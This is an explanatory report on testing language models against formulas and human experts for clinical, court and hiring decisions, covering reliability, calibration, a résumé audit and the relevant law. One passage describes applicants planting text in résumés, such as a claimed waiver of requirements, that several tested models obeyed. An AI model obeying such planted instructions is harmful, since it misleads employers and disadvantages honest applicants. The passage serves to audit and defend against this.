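An agent that can see both a formula's score and the patient's file may follow the score or overrule it. People often distrust algorithms, especially after seeing them make a mistake, and a model that learned from human writing might do the same.

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reports two tests of this. In one, run in mid-2024, eight models rated from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or predicting recidivism. Every model rated the human expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

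Bo and colleagues then had the same models bet $100 on either a human expert or an algorithm. The prompt listed ten past predictions by each, along with what had happened. One was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and each was the better predictor in half of the trials. The models now favored the algorithm, betting on it 69.6% of the time on recidivism. When both predictors were called algorithms, the models had no consistent preference, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" had probably caused them to favor the algorithm.

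In January 2026 they repeated both tests with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the chance of picking the better predictor on a typical task, calculated from the regressions they fitted to the bets.

| Models | Better predictor was the human expert | Better predictor was the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
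| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

The bias in the bets had almost disappeared, and what remained could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The stated ratings had changed direction. The models now rated the algorithm above the expert more often than the reverse, although the average gap was close to zero. How much an agent says it trusts a formula is therefore a poor guide to how it will use one, and results like these may not hold for the next version of the model.

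These bets are easier than the decision an agent faces in a clinic. Picking the predictor that was right nine times out of ten takes no medical judgment, whereas an agent with a risk calculator has to decide whether one patient is an exception. Some evidence on that kind of decision comes from the Florida cases, where adding the COMPAS prediction to the prompt made language models more accurate, so they must have made some use of it. They could still have been more or less accurate than a court that simply followed COMPAS.

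Suppose a formula correctly predicts the outcomes of 66 of 100 defendants, and an agent reverses 20 of the formula's 100 predictions. If the agent can't tell which predictions are wrong, about 13 of the 20 it reverses were right, and accuracy falls from 66% to about 60%. Reversing yes-or-no predictions for a group of defendants raises accuracy only if the formula is wrong about more than half of them. An agent that reversed only three predictions, all of them wrong, would raise accuracy to 69%.

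### Where the formula falls short

The main practical objection to formulas is that fitting one requires outcome data, which many institutions don't have. Under Dawes's rule, an employer that hires 30 people a year for a job and wants to use six cues would need three to four years of hires, and by then the job may have changed. Training a language model takes far more data. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) notes that a widely used set of scored essays has about 15,000 examples, while an interviewer may write new questions every year. It therefore studies prompts with a few scored examples instead. Language models beat fitted formulas when Bigan and Dufour gave both data on only ten past patients.

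An employer without outcome data can still avoid holistic judgment by having a language model code the cues and a formula weight them equally. Equal weighting was enough to beat the experts in the samples that Kuncel and colleagues reviewed. It produces only a ranking, which is enough for choosing whom to interview, but a court that detains people above a 40% risk needs a probability, and estimating one requires outcome data.

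False cues are another problem, because a formula gives them the same weights as true ones. Luke Treglown, a colleague of Akhtar's, describes a loop in which applicants use AI to write their résumés and employers use AI to screen them. If an applicant's software copies every requirement from the job advertisement into the résumé, the employer's model will code every cue as "yes".

A formula can miss a rare fact that settles a case, an objection that goes back to Meehl's example of Professor Glotz and his broken leg. Suppose a patient's note says that she has decided to stop dialysis. If only two of 2,000 past patients did so, a regression can't estimate a reliable weight for that fact, and the lasso would probably drop it. More likely, nobody put it on the list of questions, so the formula would give her the same risk as a similar patient who continues treatment. A language model that reads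 the whole note could notice her decision.

But a model that looks for exceptions may find too many. Vivid details like the trip to Nigeria misled even the strongest models more often than they misled clinicians. If a model with this tendency could change the formula's score, it would often replace a good prediction with a worse one. It is safer to have the model quote any important fact missing from the list of cues, and to give a person the quotes along with the formula's unchanged score. This works only if the model flags few enough cases that the person has time to read them.

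## What to test before use in clinics, courts and hiring

A hospital, court or employer can test a language model on its own past cases before relying on it. Half of the test can be done without knowing how those cases turned out, and takes a few hundred calls to the model. In the measurements so far, changing the model usually alters answers more than repeating the question does, so a test that only repeats the question will understate how much the answers can vary. As of December 2026, few laws require a test of accuracy or consistency. The EU's rules on both will not apply to systems used in hiring and courts until December 2027, and the best-known American rules on automated hiring are about discrimination.

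### A test on past cases

Suppose a county court is considering a model that estimates the risk of rearrest. Before testing it, the court collects several hundred closed files, fixes the prompt, and records the exact model version.

1. Run 100 files twice with nothing changed.
2. Have a second clerk write up the same 100 files from the same records, and run those. Rewording only the instructions would miss the differences between clerks.
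3. Run the files through a second model from another company.
4. Fit two regressions to the facts in the files. One predicts rearrest, and the language model has to beat it. The other predicts the language model's answers and shows how it weighs the facts.
5. Compare the predicted probabilities with what happened to local defendants, and correct them if necessary.
6. Repeat all this whenever the provider updates the model or somebody edits the prompt.

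The regression on the model's answers should include things that ought not to matter, such as the length of the file. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows why with simulated ratings of short texts written by language learners. The average of the models' ratings correlated 0.88 with the human average, and repeated runs agreed closely. Yet the models gave higher ratings to longer texts than the human raters did, and only a regression on length revealed this bias. Kishore built it into the data, so the example shows that the usual checks can miss a bias, but not how common such biases are.

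The number of files needed depends on what is being tested. If 10 of 100 decisions flip between the two clerks' versions, the true flip rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. Even if none of 30 decisions flips, the true rate could still be 10%. Checking calibration takes more files. A court that wants 200 rearrests for a calibration curve needs 500 files if 40% of released defendants are rearrested, and 2,000 if 10% are. Comparing the model with the regression also takes many files. With 500 files and 100 rearrests, an AUC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.06, although the comparison is somewhat more precise when both methods judge the same people.

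### How many wordings, models and runs

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, splits the variation in scores into its sources and then predicts how reliable an average of several scores would be. Kishore applies it to language models. Let C be the variance between cases, which is the part a user wants. Let W be the variance that arises because different wordings favor different cases, M the same for different models, B the part specific to one combination of wording and model, and R the variation between identical runs. With w wordings, m models and r runs of each combination,

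error variance = W/w + M/m + B/(w × m) + R/(w × m × r)

reliability = C / (C + error variance)

In Kishore's simulation, C is 1.089, W is 0.052, M is 0.154, B is 0.072 and R is 0.108. Using two wordings and two models, with one run each, gives an error variance of 0.026 + 0.077 + 0.018 + 0.027 = 0.148 and a reliability of 1.089/(1.089 + 0.148) = 0.88.

| Wordings × models × runs | Calls per case | Reliability |
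|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

A tester who only repeated one prompt on one model would have found agreement of about 0.93 between runs and thought the scores were excellent. The formula covers only how cases are ranked. If decisions depend on a cutoff, differences in average severity between prompt wordings and between models also count as errors, which lowers the reliability of a single call to 0.67.

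These figures follow from the variances Kishore chose. Messing (2026) measured such variances on real data in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Three models judged whether 141 chatbot answers were safe, using five prompt wordings, three temperatures and eight runs of each combination, 50,760 calls in total. Disagreement between models about particular answers made up 44% of the variance, while wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which compared three prompting strategies, also reports that the choice of prompt accounted for a small share of the variance.

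Those small shares for wording may understate its effect. Messing's five versions were a language model's paraphrases of one instruction, so they were probably more alike than two clerks' write-ups would be, and Messing calls the estimate a lower bound. In Zhang and colleagues' test, stating odds as a chance of failure instead of success changed about a third of the answers. The shares also depend on which cases are in the test. In Żatuchin (2026), *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, the language of the question accounted for 26% of the variance in one set of scores, but 5% without the English answers. A court should therefore measure these shares on its own cases rather than rely on published ones.

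Messing recommends a pilot of at least 30 cases, with two prompt wordings and three runs of each (180 calls), to find the largest source of variation. Usable estimates require three wordings and five runs of each (450 calls), plus a second model on some of the cases. Messing's aim was to precisely estimate an average over many cases, such as the share of answers that are safe. Decisions about individuals require more test cases, because rare changes in the model's answer matter too.

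A court could do a simple version with 400 model calls and a spreadsheet. It would run 100 files through model A twice, then through model A with the second clerk's write-ups, and then through model B. For each comparison, it would take the difference between the two estimates for each defendant, subtract the average difference, square the results and average them. Suppose the results, in squared percentage points, are as follows.

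| Comparison | Average squared difference | After subtracting the run-to-run part | Variance (half of that) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same file twice | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Two clerks | 50 | 32 | 16 |
| Two models | 90 | 72 | 36 |

The halving is necessary because each difference contains random variation from two estimates. Typical deviations are therefore 3 points between runs, 4 between clerks and 6 between models. The next table uses these numbers to compare designs. It leaves out the variation specific to one combination of clerk and model, which would take more calls to estimate. The last column is for a defendant whose estimate would average 45% over many clerks and models, in a court with a detention threshold of 40%.

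| Design | Calls per defendant | Typical deviation | Chance of falling below 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 1 | 7.8 points | 26% |
| Five runs | 5 | 7.3 points | 25% |
| Four write-ups, one model | 4 | 6.5 points | 22% |
| Two write-ups, two models | 4 | 5.3 points | 17% |
| Four write-ups, three models | 12 | 4.1 points | 11% |

Running the model five times costs five times as much as running it once and barely helps. Software can write up each file four ways by reordering the facts or switching between a list and a paragraph, which would be too expensive to do by hand.

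Most courts, however, will use only one model. The variance of 36 between models then drops out of the calculation, and averaging four write-ups brings the deviation down to 2.5 points (√(16/4 + 9/4)). The test result looks excellent, but the way model A in particular reads each case still affects every estimate. Kishore's reliability for four wordings and three models rises from 0.93 to 0.98 in the same way if those three models are the only ones of interest. The higher figure is legitimate, but it only describes how consistently this panel judges. Finding out whether model A or model B reads the cases better requires comparing their estimates with outcomes.

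### Clinics: alarms and who sees them

Many hospitals will use a risk estimate to set off an alarm at a fixed threshold. The right threshold depends on what the two kinds of error cost. If B is the benefit of catching a patient who is getting worse and C is the cost of a false alarm, an alarm is worthwhile when the patient's risk p satisfies

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If missing a patient is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should go off at a predicted risk of 10%. This assumes that the prediction is a real probability. If a model predicts twice the true risk for everyone, the alarm goes off at a true risk of 5%, so the hospital acts as though a missed patient were 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

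A fixed threshold also works only if the scale stays the same. Suppose an update raises every patient's log-odds by 0.5. Patients who used to score 6.3% now score 10%, so the ward gets more alarms even though its patients haven't changed.

Noise matters more when a hospital scores the same patient many times. Suppose a patient's estimates average 6%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. A single run exceeds a 10% alarm threshold only about 2% of the time, but hourly runs give a 42% chance of at least one false alarm in a day. A regression would give the same score all day unless the patient's measurements changed. The hospital could require two high scores in a row, but this would slow its response.

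Staff who treat the patients should not see the model's estimates during the test. If they acted on the estimates, some patients who would otherwise have died would survive, and a good model would appear to overestimate risk. This problem is unavoidable once the system is in use, so the hospital should keep the test results for comparison.

Hospitals also need to choose who sees the model's estimate. A nurse who gets an alarm can look at the patient and find that nothing is wrong, but a doctor who sees "60%" while deciding whether to continue aggressive treatment may have no similar way to check it. If doctors recorded their own estimates before seeing the model's, the hospital could measure how much they revise them afterwards and whether the revisions are more accurate.

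### Courts: like cases, reasons and acceptance

Courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, but two defendants with the same facts rarely have identical files. The comparison between the two clerks is therefore more relevant to a court than the comparison between two runs.

Defendants also need to be able to challenge the reasons for a decision. Suppose the 24-year-old man shows that he has two prior convictions, not three. The logistic regression's estimate falls from 55% to 50%, and anyone can check the arithmetic. If a language model's estimate also falls by 5 points, the cause could be the correction or chance, because two identical runs in the example above typically differ by about 4 points. Averaging 20 runs with two convictions and 20 with three would reduce the typical difference due to chance to about 1 point. His lawyer would need access to the prompt and the exact model to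 do that, and would still not know why the model gives a conviction that much weight.

Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that consistency alone does not make machine decisions acceptable. They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between pursuing a goal efficiently and acting on values. Standardized answers are an advantage in legal research or document review, where someone can check the result. They argue that justice in sentencing depends on attention to the particular person, so applying one pattern to everyone can make decisions more uniform but less legitimate.

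About 79% of lawyers in one survey used AI tools, but only 9% of US judges surveyed thought courts should use them. Surveys also found that about 70% of the public supported an auxiliary role for AI in courts, while 2% had high trust in it for key decisions.

These surveys asked different people different questions, so they cannot show that people object to consistency. Judges and the public may instead doubt that the answers are correct. Zhang and Xu also cite 35% trust in the judicial system, but that figure seems to describe the courts in general, not AI. Repeated runs on Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's appeals showed that the models are not always as consistent as assumed in the argument.

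The argument for human judges has a stronger version that doesn't depend on surveys. A judge can be persuaded by a fact that nobody anticipated, must sign the decision, and answers to a higher court. A defendant could reasonably prefer such a judge even if the judge is slightly less accurate than a model. The argument also applies against replacing the judge with a regression, which would ignore an unanticipated fact altogether. It supports keeping the judge, but it doesn't show whether the judge should see an estimate from a language model, from a formula or from neither.

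### Hiring: yes or no, 1 to 5, or 0 to 100

A missing qualification can lower a model's judgment of a résumé or leave it unchanged, depending on the form of answer an employer requests. In *Can AI Judge You?*, an audit from November 2026, Roy, Majumdar and Deb wrote a basic résumé for each of 14 jobs in India that met the job's requirements exactly. They removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones, for a total of 210 résumés. Four open models judged each résumé 20 times at temperature 0. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which the average judgment fell when required qualifications were missing.

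| Model | One missing: yes or no | One missing: 1 to 5 | One missing: 0 to 100 | Three missing: yes or no | Three missing: 1 to 5 | Three missing: 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 9 | 12 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Nemotron's shortlisting rate did not fall for 12 of the 14 jobs, even when the candidate lacked three mandatory qualifications. MiniMax's average score for one software job fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three were missing, but it still shortlisted every version of the candidate every time.

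The comparison somewhat favors the 0 to 100 scale, because even a tiny fall in the score counted as a response. A score that moved at random would fall for about 7 of the 14 jobs, whereas a yes-or-no answer that never changes counts as no response. But with every model, the score fell for at least 11 jobs, clearly more than expected by chance.

An employer that uses scores has to choose a cutoff. Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated each model's own "shortlist" and "reject" decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron and 73 for the other two. An employer that kept a cutoff of 60 while switching from Nemotron to DeepSeek could interview quite different people. These cutoffs reflect only the models' own decisions, and checking calibration would require data on how the people hired performed.

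Asking which of two résumés is better introduced a bias towards the one shown second. Nemotron and DeepSeek picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate's résumé came first. An employer who compares candidates this way should run each pair in both orders.

The audit also tested a checklist on which the model marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but their detection rates for removed ones ranged from 26% (MiniMax) to 87% (DeepSeek). An employer who wants a language model to record the facts and a formula to combine them should first test whether the model detects removed qualifications, since the formula cannot correct for a qualification that the model wrongly marks as present for almost everyone.

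Applicants can add text to a résumé to manipulate a model's decision, such as a claim that a manager has already waived the requirements. Three of the four models tested often obeyed such text. Telling the models not to take instructions from résumés, and marking the résumé text with a special symbol, greatly reduced this for MiniMax and DeepSeek, but Nemotron still obeyed. In all 93 cases where such text reversed a decision, the model's stated reasons or its assessment of the qualifications also had new problems, so reading the explanation is a poor way to catch a manipulated decision.

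Fifteen experts reviewed sample pairs of these résumés, and about 80% of their judgments agreed with the intended order. As in Castleman and colleagues' test, the better candidate in each pair is better by design, so the audit cannot show whether any of these scores predicts performance at work. An employer can still reuse the method with little effort by deleting a required qualification from 50 résumés it has already received and checking whether the decision changes.

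### What the law requires

The high-risk areas under the EU's AI Act include employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The duties for these areas will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The original date was August 2026. The EU postponed it through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the law firm Cooley.

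*Article 15*, published by the European Commission, contains the duty closest to the test above. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, perform consistently throughout their life and be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. The developer must state the accuracy in the instructions. "Consistently" seems to mean that accuracy must not decline over time, and a model could meet that requirement while still giving one person two different answers. The act also sets no numerical threshold. Standards might set one, but by October 2026 the only finished standard for high-risk systems covered quality management.

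The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires hospitals, courts and employers that use a system to assign trained people to oversee it, ensure that input data they control is relevant and representative, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that they are subject to it. It does not explicitly require them to compare predictions with local outcomes.

People affected will also have a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR. This right starts in August 2026, according to *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It may have little effect before December 2027, because the rules on high-risk systems in these areas do not apply until then.

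An employer cannot easily avoid these duties by calling its tool an assistant. In guidance on job-matching tools, the European Commission says the act's exemptions do not cover a system whose recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. In health care, the Commission says a system that checks whether somebody is eligible for a mammogram is high-risk, but one that only identifies people who need preventive care can fall outside that category.

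In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from medical device rules if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. A formula with a few visible inputs meets this condition more easily than a language model, whose stated reasons may not match how it weighted the inputs.

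New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools, which compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. Castleman and colleagues cite the law as requiring audits of validity and fairness, but comparing selection rates doesn't test validity, because a tool that picked applicants at random would do very well. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell applicants about their use of it.

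In *Mobley v. Workday*, the most closely watched lawsuit, Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his age, race and disabilities. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday as an agent of those employers. In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

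| Rule | Accuracy or consistency | Discrimination | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, but with no set level | Partly, through rules on data | Yes |
| US exemption for clinical software | No | No | Clinician must be able to check the basis |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | No | Yearly audit | No |
| Illinois | No | Yes | No |
| US employment discrimination law | Only as a defense | Yes | No |

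The last row reflects US law on hiring tests. If a test rejects one race or sex more often, the employer can defend it by showing that it is related to the job. But an employer whose test selects all groups at the same rate doesn't have to show that it selects good workers.

### A human makes the final decision

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that choices such as prompt wording shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They say language-model ratings should be used for hiring or diagnosis only as advice under strict human oversight.

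Oversight only helps if the human notices mistakes. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations changed résumé reviewers' decisions, and research in which managers who overrode test-based recommendations hired people who left sooner. So reviewers can make mistakes both by following advice and by rejecting it. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that too many people see oversight as "a panacea".

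The AI Act addresses part of this problem. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that this focus on developers neglects the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A recruiter who has one morning to review 400 recommendations may know about automation bias and still approve them without checking each one.

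An institution can also test its reviewers by slipping 50 recommendations it knows are wrong into the normal queue of a trial run and counting how many the reviewers catch. It should log every time a reviewer overrules the model and later check who was right. Reviewers could concentrate on cases where different models or prompt wordings give different answers. Messing had 45 combinations of model, prompt wording and temperature judge 50 texts, and compared the results with the majority judgment of nine human raters. The more the combinations disagreed about a text, the less accurate they tended to be (a correlation of −0.68).

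Defenders of language models reasonably point out that the alternative is often a person whose estimates are noisier. Suppose a probation officer's estimates are 2 points too high on average with a standard deviation of 10 points, while a model's are 8 points too high with a standard deviation of 2. The officer's typical error is 10.2 points (√(2² + 10²)) and the model's is 8.2. The court needs outcome data to discover the model's 8-point bias. It can then subtract 8 points from each of the model's estimates, but it can't correct the officer's noise this way.

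The court can measure whether officers are noisier than the model by having two officers judge the same 100 files and one of them judge those files again a month later. If the officers are noisier, that is a reason to stop relying on their unaided judgment, but not yet a reason to prefer the language model to the regression from step 4. The regression has no run-to-run noise and has usually ranked people at least as well as the language model when there were enough past cases to fit it.
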